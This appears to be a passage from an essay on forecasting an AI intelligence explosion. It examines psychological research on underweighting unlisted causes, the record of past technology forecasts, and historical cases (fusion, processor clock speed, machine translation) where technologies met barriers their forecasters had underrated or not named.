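The explanations have different consequences for a forecaster. If credibility were the only cause, she would avoid the error by writing her own list, because she would have no expert to defer to. Ambiguity would have little effect on her total, since an obstacle counted under the wrong heading still gets some probability. Availability is the most worrying, because a little effort can help a mechanic remember the ignition system but can't help a forecaster remember an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

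*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared people who knew more and less about the subject of a fault tree. Those who knew more were more accurate, but even they did not adjust completely for the missing branches. Expertise in AI may not help a forecaster as much in setting her reserve for unlisted obstacles, because the experts in these experiments already knew about the missing causes and she does not.

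### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", roughly the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

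P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is support. Breaking a description into named parts usually increases its support. Suppose a forecaster feels support of 6 for "an explosion by 2035" and 4 for "something prevents it". She gives the explosion 0.6. A colleague then asks her to consider "a ban, a chip shortage or something else" instead, and the support for these three together comes to 6. Her probability for the explosion drops to 0.5, although the second description covers exactly the same futures as the first.

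Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital physicians, who read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" on the short list covers the same illnesses as the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long one. Physicians with the short list gave these illnesses a probability of 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave them a total of 69 per cent.

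The probability physicians gave to gastroenteritis fell by about half, from 31 per cent to 16. Since each physician's figures had to add up to 100, the probability of ectopic pregnancy must have fallen from about 19 per cent to about 15. The ratio between the two probabilities fell from roughly 1.6 to nearly 1, whereas under reverse Bayesianism it would have stayed the same.

Forgetting could explain this result, but not the next one. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 experienced physicians the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within the year, living one to ten years, or living more than ten years. Physicians know without being reminded that a patient who survives the year may live for five more. Yet their average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164 instead of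 100. Each group gave too much probability to the outcome it was asked about and too little to the unspecified rest.

Redelmeier and colleagues thought the physicians might have taken the question as a hint that the outcome was likely, but that this could not fully explain the result, partly because the physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. The researchers also gave the case to 149 medical students, asking half for the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital and half for the chance that he would die. The answers were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99. If people simply inflated the chance of whatever they were asked about, this total should also have been well above 100.

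These results suggest that forecasters will tend to give too little probability to "something else prevents it", their equivalent of "none of the above". But they don't show that the longer list always gives the better answer. In the heart attack case, every group's figure was higher than the frequency in the medical literature, so the specific descriptions were getting too much probability. The different answers from the two lists show only that at least one group was wrong, and the physicians who gave 69 per cent to the remaining abdominal illnesses may also have estimated too high.

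Tversky and Koehler also found that people's combined estimates for the parts exceeded their estimate for the whole by less when they judged frequencies instead of probabilities. A forecaster might therefore do better to ask how many of 100 similar projects would fail for an unlisted reason. This would not eliminate the problem, since people in the car experiment underestimated unlisted causes even though they were already estimating how many of 100 failures each cause produced.

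Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into parts and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. This is easy for named obstacles. A forecaster can split "energy shortage" into a lack of transformers, a lack of generating capacity and a refusal by the local utility. The reserve can't be split this way because the obstacles in it have no names. At most, a forecaster can divide it by kind, perhaps using Chalmers's headings, but that creates another difficulty.

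### How a long list can inflate the total

People also tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are shown. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, called this partition dependence. They suggested that people start by giving each category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the effect with separate events and with ranges of a quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

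In a simple version of the idea, each stated probability is a weighted average of the equal share and what the person believes. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an explosion is 0.7, and the equal share has a weight of 0.3. If the only categories are "explosion" and "no explosion", the equal share is 0.5 and she states 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.64. If "no explosion" is split into eight named obstacles and a catch-all, there are ten categories, so the equal share is 0.1 and she states 0.52. The obstacles' total rises from 0.36 to 0.48 only because they are listed separately.

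The same tendency distorts the reserve, and the length of the list determines the direction. If she believes the reserve should be 0.1, she states 0.17 when the list has three categories and 0.085 when it has twenty. Neither change reflects how many obstacles remain undiscovered. If she divides the reserve among Chalmers's three headings, it gets three equal shares instead of one and will probably grow.

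Fox and Clemen argued that older explanations of the fault-tree results, including availability and ambiguity, could not fully account for partition dependence. Partition dependence probably cannot fully account for the fault-tree results either. On the full list, "all other problems" and the three branches that the researchers later removed made up four of seven categories, an equal share of 0.57. On a short list, "all other problems" was one of four categories, an equal share of 0.25. People who considered only the number of categories would therefore have lowered their estimate of the combined probability by 0.32. The laypeople lowered theirs by 0.33 and 0.38, even though they were clearly considering other things, since they gave the battery five times as much probability as vandalism. The mechanics' estimate fell by 0.22, which spreading probability evenly across the categories could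 explain on its own.

Examples can also lower a probability judgement. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people may judge a category less probable when they see unlikely examples of it than when they see none. A forecaster who illustrates "something else" with a solar storm and a cult of saboteurs may therefore give it a lower probability than one who lists no examples.

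Any way of drawing up the list therefore affects the estimate. As a precaution, a forecaster can estimate the reserve several times, with short and long lists, and treat the spread of answers as a rough measure of how much the wording matters. If her answers range from 0.05 to 0.25, she does not have a firm opinion about its size.

### Late theses and imagined setbacks

The experiments described so far mostly compare judgements with other judgements, whereas research on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, compares forecasts with what happened. It also comes closer to the forecaster's problem because participants have no complete list of what could delay them.

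In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their honours theses. The average prediction was 33.9 days. The students also predicted an average of 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 48.6 days if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days on average. About 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

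The worst-case question resembles a request for a reserve, since "everything" includes setbacks the students had not thought of. In response, they added about 15 days to their predictions, but the average delay was nearly 22. Forecasters who add an allowance to a published AI timeline for what their model omits could also add too little. However, the students' delays may not have come from unlisted obstacles. A student might have known that her supervisor was slow but thought it would not matter this time. A larger reserve would then have given her the right date, even though her mistake was underrating an obstacle she already knew about.

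Imagining setbacks does not seem to improve predictions much. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) had people write out pessimistic scenarios before predicting when they would finish a task. The predictions hardly changed, because people found the scenarios implausible and set them aside. This seems to conflict with support theory, according to which describing ways to fail should make failure look more probable. One difference is that the physicians were dividing probability among a set of diagnoses, while people planning their own work can write down a bad outcome and still base their predicted finish date on the plan.

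Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not those of others. An engineer at an AI company who predicts when the company will automate its research is partly forecasting her own work. The thesis results are weaker evidence that an outside forecaster's dates are too early, because he is predicting other people's work.

Buehler and colleagues found that they could remove the bias by having people describe how the current task might go if it went as their earlier work usually had. Thinking about past projects was not enough on its own, because people explained away old delays as bad luck that would not recur.

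## How often have technology forecasts been right?

To learn from past cases as Buehler's students did, someone forecasting an intelligence explosion needs to know how earlier technology forecasts turned out. Several researchers have collected old forecasts and counted how many were right.

### Four collections of old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the forecasts from 1, for "a truly remarkable prediction", to 5, for "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred were. The experts rated the forecast of widespread business use of computers well, and those of human hibernation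 and mining with nuclear explosives badly. Kahn and Wiener listed only innovations they expected to happen, so the misses were innovations that came late or never.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more successes. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, took them to mean that 90 to 95 of the hundred would come true. He supported this reading with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Five-to-one odds imply a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought everything on the main list was more likely than that. He allows that they may have meant something weaker, perhaps as low as 65 per cent for some items, but they would still have been overconfident.

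Military forecasts did much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. They counted a system as existing if it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Most of the statements predicted that a system would exist, so a miss usually meant that the system did not exist.

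Before scoring the forecasts, Kott and Perconti removed their caveats. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 provided that research in some field went well, they changed this to a plain claim that it would be available by 2020. This is like deleting "absent defeaters" from Chalmers's premises. A forecast therefore counted as wrong even if it failed only because its condition wasn't met. This was hard on the original writers, but it makes the score more useful to anyone who wants an unconditional probability.

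Science-fiction writers make an interesting comparison because they became famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to study the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and he describes the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Among predictions for at least thirty years ahead, Asimov had 23 right and 29 wrong (44 per cent right), Clarke 129 and 148 (47 per cent), and Heinlein 19 and 41 (32 per cent). These percentages exclude ambiguous cases, and counting those as misses would lower them to 35, 40 and 28 per cent. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the writer's average time horizon. The scores therefore can't show whether the writers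 tended to be too early or too late.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the strictest test of predicted dates. It examined forecasts for ten or more years ahead from 16 documents, published between 1964 and 2000, on technology, the economy, population, energy and the environment. Of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check, it established the outcomes of 435. A forecast succeeded only if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About a third of the forecasts succeeded, including 47 of the 128 about technology. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did about as well as those for ten, but the rule allowed them larger errors, up to nine years for a thirty-year forecast.

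Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. Under her rule, a 2025 forecast of superintelligence in 2035 would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2030. An unlisted enabler (an unforeseen development that makes a technology arrive sooner or more easily than forecast) might explain such a failure, but an obstacle could not. Her result gives forecasters a reason to allow for surprises in both directions instead of only moving their dates later. But it covers only events that eventually happened, since an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast.

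### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was hard to learn much from her results or from the earlier studies.

Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that beat people at chess would count. Researchers usually leave out the vaguest statements, as Kott and Perconti did, and they can't always find the facts needed to check the precise ones. Mullins's team could not settle more than 40 per cent of the forecasts it had judged clear enough to assess. The hit rates therefore describe the forecasts that were easiest to check, and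 nobody knows whether the rest did better or worse.

Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so their hit rates alone don't show whether they were overconfident. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 per cent sure. Karnofsky makes a similar distinction in defence of the science-fiction writers. He thinks past forecasters were often too confident, but that a hit rate of 40 to 50 per cent on interesting predictions is respectable, and good enough to make forecasts of transformative AI worth taking seriously. That may be right, but such a hit rate doesn't support being 90 per cent sure of an explosion.

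It is also hard to know how difficult the predictions were. Anyone can score well by predicting the obvious, so Arb tried to account for difficulty by grading how far each prediction departed from what people already believed. Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right, while Clarke got 14 of 24, which was better than his overall rate. However, the graders knew the outcomes, which may have affected how difficult the predictions looked to them.

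Survivorship can also bias the sample. People are more likely to reprint and remember a striking success than a dull failure, and critics keep repeating a few spectacular mistakes. Muehlhauser noticed that writers on both sides of the argument mostly rely on hand-picked examples of this kind. Karnofsky tried to avoid the problem through his choice of authors.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these difficulties by writing precise questions for political experts in advance. He gave them a complete set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he could compare the experts with random guessing. But this also meant the experts never had to set aside any probability for "something else".

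### Choosing the reference class

The base rate depends heavily on which forecasts count as comparable. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), which Mullins co-authored, found that only 14 per cent of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, according to Kott and Perconti's summary. Mullins's later figure, from the same research group, was 37 per cent. Both studies used the 30 per cent timing rule, so much of the difference probably comes from the choice of documents.

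| Forecasts | Scored by | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than ten years ahead | Fye and colleagues | 14 |
| Expert opinion, ten or more years ahead | Mullins | 16 |
| Technology, ten or more years ahead | Mullins | 37 |
| Kahn and Wiener, fields other than computing and communication | Albright | below about 50 |
| Kahn and Wiener, computing and communication | Albright | about 80 |
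| Military technology with physical effects | Kott and Perconti | 65 |
| Military technology for handling information | Kott and Perconti | 87 |

Almost all of the expert forecasts in Mullins's study came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the 16 per cent may reflect that report more than experts in general.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could argue that AI forecasts belong with computing forecasts, which did well in three separate studies. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, although their data did not show why. Albright suggested that forecasters could extend existing trends, since in 1967 computing power was already rising steadily and its cost was falling. This supports forecasts of how much computing power AI companies will have more than it supports the claim that AI systems will start designing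 better successors, because there is no long record of that process to extend. The RAND prediction of high-IQ machines was also a computing forecast.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened later and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Assuming that nothing dramatic will happen is also a forecast, and in Wise's study predictions that things would stay the same were neither significantly more nor less accurate than predictions of change. Expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy.

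Construction projects vary just as widely. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nuclear power plants cost on average 120 per cent more than planned, while solar power projects cost only 1 per cent more. Fewer than one in ten of all the projects in Flyvbjerg's database met both their budget and their schedule. Flyvbjerg attributes the gap between nuclear and solar mainly to repetition. Builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times and get better at it, whereas a nuclear plant is closer to a single enormous object. An AI data centre has features of both, since it contains thousands of identical chips but may also need a new power station and a local government's permission. The overrun a forecaster expects could therefore range from almost nothing to more than the original budget, depending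 on whether they compare the data centre to a solar farm or a nuclear plant.

### From a count to a probability

Once a forecaster has chosen a reference class, she can turn the count into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event occurred in k of n past cases, the rule estimates the chance that it will occur in the next case as

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. The rule follows from Bayes's theorem if, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every underlying rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. It stops her from concluding that something is impossible because it hasn't happened yet. If 12 of 40 comparable projects were stopped within the forecast period, the estimate is 13/42, or about 0.31.

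With 40 real cases, the imaginary cases have little effect on the estimate, but the choice of class can still change it a great deal. Suppose 10 of the 40 were software projects and only one of those stopped. The estimate from software alone is 2/12, or 0.17, and from the other 30 projects it is 12/32, or 0.38. The forecaster also shouldn't use 0.31 as her reserve, because it is the chance of being stopped by any obstacle, named or not. If the records showed that obstacles nobody had named stopped 4 of the 12 projects, the reserve would be 5/42, or about 0.12.

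Tom Davidson applied the same idea to AI in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021). He treated each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, as an attempt to build human-level AI. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20 per cent for the next sixteen. But the rule would have given a chance of one half for the first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson instead based the first-year chance on other ambitious goals in science and technology. If that chance was 1/300, the chance after n failures is 1/(300 + n). After 64 failures, this gives 1/364 for the next year and about 4 per cent for the next sixteen. He got higher figures when he counted attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by years, since both had grown quickly. His central estimate was about 8 per cent by 2036.

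Davidson meant this as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about how AI was progressing. That evidence has since changed a great deal. AI companies have shifted to AI-written code, for example, but his formula takes no account of such developments. Five more years without human-level AI would lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/369. A forecaster also can't use the formula to decide how large her reserve should be, because the 92 per cent probability that human-level AI does not arrive by 2036 combines slow progress, named obstacles and unlisted ones.

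### How far trends go wrong

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used past costs for 53 technologies to study the size of forecast errors, which a count of hits and misses ignores. The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, as Moore's law describes for computer chips. Farmer and Lafond modeled this as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock. They then made forecasts for past years using only earlier data and compared them with the actual costs. A formula they derived from the model predicted the spread of errors well across technologies and time horizons.

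In the simplest version of such a model, the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K. Someone who estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead will make an error with a variance of

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from a small error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. If m is 5, the standard deviation is about 3.2K for a five-year forecast and 10K for a twenty-year forecast.

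This method allows for some surprises without naming them. Everything that disturbed costs in the past contributes to K, whether or not anyone foresaw it, including unlisted enablers that made costs fall faster. The main gap is again survivorship bias. Nobody keeps recording a technology's cost after companies abandon it, so the data can show how often progress slowed down or sped up, but they will include few technologies that an obstacle stopped for good.

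Forecasters also can't remove much of the error by checking one trend against another. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. If both methods give the same date for an advance in AI, their agreement is weak evidence for it.

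### Forecasts about AI

Early predictions of human-level AI give little reason for confidence in such forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, although the predictions were made across several decades. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed.

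The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted a singularity, made many forecasts for specific years in 1999. According to Karnofsky, scorers rated about as many of his forecasts for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Mullins found no such decline in accuracy over longer periods, but Kurzweil was forecasting rapid change in many fields at once and tended to expect it too soon.

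Recent forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that experts had underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities. AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, overestimated the speed of progress. The group compared the scenario with events and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, a figure it later revised to nearly 75 per cent.

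At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a development the scenario placed two years ahead would take about 37 months, and at 75 per cent, 32 months. These figures assume the ratio stays the same. In the scenario, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so a small early delay could grow if that feedback is weaker than the group expected, or disappear if it is stronger. The comparison also tests only the early part of the forecast, and a scenario that is right about benchmarks could still be wrong about whether an explosion follows.

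A slower pace than the AI Futures Project predicted could mean that AI developers ran into an obstacle nobody had named, or that the project underestimated the effect of obstacles it already knew about.

### Why forecasts miss

The same uncertainty applies to the older collections, because their scorers recorded whether a forecast was right but seldom why it was wrong. Some forecasts missed for reasons unrelated to obstacles. Kott and Perconti point out that a technology may lack a predicted function because armies no longer want that function. Asimov predicted in 1964 that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Hovercraft already existed, and the most likely reason they did not replace cars is that wheels worked well enough.

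Other misses involved obstacles that people had already named. Kahn and Wiener predicted excavation with nuclear explosives four years after the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty restricting such explosions because of fallout, so they underrated this obstacle.

A miss rate can therefore set only an upper limit on the share of forecasts that failed because of unlisted obstacles. About 55 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts missed. If unlisted obstacles caused a third of those misses, a forecaster making similar predictions should have reserved a probability of about 0.18 for them. If they caused a tenth, the figure would be about 0.06. Choosing between such figures would require finding out what stopped each failed technology and whether anyone had described that obstacle beforehand.

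## Technologies that met barriers their forecasters had not named

Forecasters have given dates for fusion power, 10-gigahertz processors, machine translation and driverless cars, and each time the technology arrived late or not at all. The records on all four are good enough to show what slowed the work and whether anyone had named the problem beforehand.

### Fusion power

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva by predicting that within two decades somebody would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electricity from fusion by 1975. Some scientists present thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative.

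Bhabha called the technical problems "formidable" without saying what they were, which is too vague to count as naming an obstacle. He took encouragement from a single precedent, nuclear fission, because less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor.

To produce power from fusion, engineers have to heat a gas to roughly 100 million degrees, which turns it into a plasma of loose electrons and nuclei. They then have to keep the plasma hot and dense long enough for it to release more energy than they put in. Most early researchers tried to hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields and ran into two problems.

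One was instability. In a common early design, a current ran through a column of plasma and created a magnetic field that squeezed it. If the column bent slightly, the field became stronger on the inside of the bend and pushed the bend further out, until the plasma hit the wall. The other problem was that even fairly stable plasma leaked particles and heat much faster than physicists had calculated from collisions between particles. On the collision theory, doubling the magnetic field should cut the leakage to a quarter. Experiments often came closer to a formula of the physicist David Bohm, in which the rate of leakage is

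D = kT / (16eB),

where T is the temperature, B is the strength of the field, and k and e are constants. Doubling the field then only halves the leakage, and heating the plasma makes it worse.

Both problems were in print before Bhabha spoke. Bohm's formula appeared in 1949, and Martin Kruskal and Martin Schwarzschild published an analysis of plasma instabilities in 1954. Bhabha may not have known how serious the problems were, because governments kept most fusion research secret until a second Geneva conference, which the international fusion project ITER describes in *Two weeks in September, 1958*. For him they may have been missed obstacles, which others knew about and he did not.

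Researchers inside the secret programmes had less excuse. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* recounts that Amasa Bishop, who directed the American fusion programme, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", given hard work and "a sprinkling of good luck". By 1958 most of his colleagues were more cautious. Time's *Monster Conference* reported that nearly all the scientists at Geneva that year thought practical fusion was many years off, though Bhabha kept to his date. By then the scientists were disagreeing about how long known problems would take to solve.

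Supporters of fusion often blame the delay on a lack of money, which probably explains part of it since the 1980s. In 1976 American officials published a plan with several levels of funding. The most generous led to a demonstration reactor in about 1990, and the lowest never led to one. Actual spending later fell below even the lowest level. But a lack of money can't explain why Bhabha's forecast failed, because his deadline had passed before the plan appeared, and the planners thought they needed another fourteen years even with all the money they could use.

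The length of the delay depends on how one reads the forecast. In 1991 JET, a European experiment in England, released more than a megawatt of fusion power for about two seconds, although heating the plasma took far more. That arguably satisfied Bhabha's own words, 16 years late. Nobody has satisfied Time's version. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Several private companies have promised electricity within a few years, but in 2026, 51 years after the deadline, no fusion plant supplies any.

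### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, so a faster clock usually means faster programs. Clock speeds rose more than thirtyfold in the 1990s. Intel's first Pentium 4, released in November 2000, ran at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion ticks a second. A month later Intel announced an experimental transistor that it said would lead to 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. In June 2001 it announced a smaller transistor and spoke of processors running at nearly 20 GHz by about 2007.

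These forecasts extended a trend that engineers had good reason to trust. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and reduce its voltage in the same proportion. A transistor that switches on every tick uses power of about

P = CV²f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make everything 1.4 times smaller. C falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of 2, while f can rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then uses half as much power. Since twice as many fit into the same area, the heat from each square centimetre stays the same. As Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, put it, designers could have faster, cheaper gates that also used less energy. The National Research Council's *The New Global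 Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) describes a set of "very convenient" properties.

The calculation depends on the voltage falling with each generation. If it stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square centimetre doubles each time.

By about 2000 engineers were running out of ways to lower the supply voltage. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, and the threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks current, because some electrons have enough thermal energy to get through. In a typical transistor of the period, each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold multiplied this leakage by about ten. Shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because the electrons' thermal energy depends only on the temperature. The insulating layers had also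 become only a few atoms thick, so electrons tunnelled through them.

Intel's engineers therefore had to choose between chips that leaked too much current and chips that got too hot. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4, and a related server chip. That October it also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4. It turned to processors with two or more cores, each of which can run a program. If slowing the clock by 20 per cent lets engineers lower the voltage by 20 per cent, each core uses 0.8³, or about half, of its former power. Two cores then do up to 1.6 times as much work as one fast core for about the same power, if programmers can divide the work between them.

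Dennard's paper had already noted that the current below the threshold voltage does not scale with the rest of the transistor, and that this would be a particular concern for memory chips, which need low leakage. This easily meets the test for a named obstacle, because the paper gave the physics an engineer would need to calculate when the trouble would start. Intel also knew about the heat. In February 2001, between the company's two announcements, its chief technologist Pat Gelsinger warned other engineers that on current trends a processor would soon produce as much heat for its size as a nuclear reactor.

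Intel had underrated this obstacle, perhaps because of its track record. Horowitz and colleagues recall that for thirty years designers could count on better technology to rescue their projects. Even after Intel met the obstacle, its engineer Mark Bohr, quoted by Rambus, conceded that Dennard's rules were no longer enough but expected new materials and transistor designs to keep progress going. He was largely right about density and total performance. But the fastest desktop processors had only just passed 6 GHz by 2024, and nobody sells one that runs at 10 GHz. The obstacle has so far prevented the clock speeds Intel forecast, although its customers got most of what they wanted in other ways.

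### Machine translation

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes how it worked. The program had a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings and followed six rules. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" could mean "angle" or "coal", so the program printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". Another rule reversed two words, so that "gyeneral mayor" became "major general".

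Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that electronic translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence." Newspapers also reported an estimate that a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

The 1954 demonstration avoided most of what makes translation hard. The rules used only neighbouring items and allowed a choice of at most two English equivalents. None of the sentences was a negative, a question or a compound, and the team wrote some dictionary codes specifically for those sentences. When the Georgetown researchers started a full-scale project in 1956, they studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

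The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had named the central difficulty three years before Dostert's forecast. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), he argued that accurate, fully automatic translation was not achievable in the foreseeable future because machines had no workable way to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. If each word in a 25-word German sentence has two possible translations, there are 2²⁵, or about 33 million, English versions. A machine could choose among them only if it knew how often words occur together, which even linguists did not know, or if it had a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to build.

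But Bar-Hillel also gave a reason for optimism, reporting that Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation had found that people could resolve nearly as much of a word's ambiguity from two words on either side as from the whole sentence. Dostert could have read this and reasonably concluded that neighbouring words would be enough for a machine too.

In 1960, Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* illustrated an obstacle to machine translation with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. No amount of surrounding text would help a machine that lacked this knowledge. Bar-Hillel found it "nothing short of amazing" that, as far as he knew, nobody had made this point about machine translation before.

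He had a motive to claim he was first, but if he was right, researchers in 1954 knew that ambiguity was a problem and did not know that solving it would take knowledge of the world. Whether the obstacle was unlisted therefore depends on how finely one sorts obstacles, and so does the Good–Turing estimate. The list included ambiguity in general but not the kind that only someone who knows about toy boxes can resolve, and that kind made the work take much longer than Dostert expected.

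Funding was again slow. The Georgetown group got no official support until June 1956, so a fairer deadline for Dostert's forecast would be between 1959 and 1961. The group missed that too. In 1966 a government committee, ALPAC, reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. *ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996) sets out the committee's reasoning. The air force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, largely because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee noticed that the 1954 sentences read better than the output of systems ten years newer, and its chairman, John Pierce, warned that small-scale experiments had proved "seriously deceptive".

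ALPAC also found that hardly anyone needed the machines. The government had no vacancies for translators, and one agency had 4,000 under contract but used only about 300 a month. Bar-Hillel had assumed the opposite in 1951, when he gave the scarcity of expert bilinguals as a reason for the research. The lack of demand is a better candidate for an unlisted obstacle than any linguistic problem. It appeared too late to explain why Dostert's forecast did not come true on time, but it helped end most American funding for about twenty years.

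Machine translation eventually succeeded through the methods Bar-Hillel had mentioned in passing in 1951. Around 1990, IBM researchers built systems that used the frequencies of words and phrases in large collections of human translations. Google launched a free service of this kind in 2006 and switched it to neural networks, a type of learning system, in 2016. Large language models have since taken over much of the field.

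Machine translation systems now compete with professional translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that when professional annotators compared systems with human translations in 15 language pairs at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, the human version was in the top group in only six. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the best system outscored the human translation in all three language pairs it examined from the 2024 competition. It also reports that annotators found errors in between 19 and 87 per cent of the human segments, depending on the year and language pair, so outscoring these translations does not show that a system is better than the best translators. The 2025 systems still had trouble with non-standard language and specialised terms.

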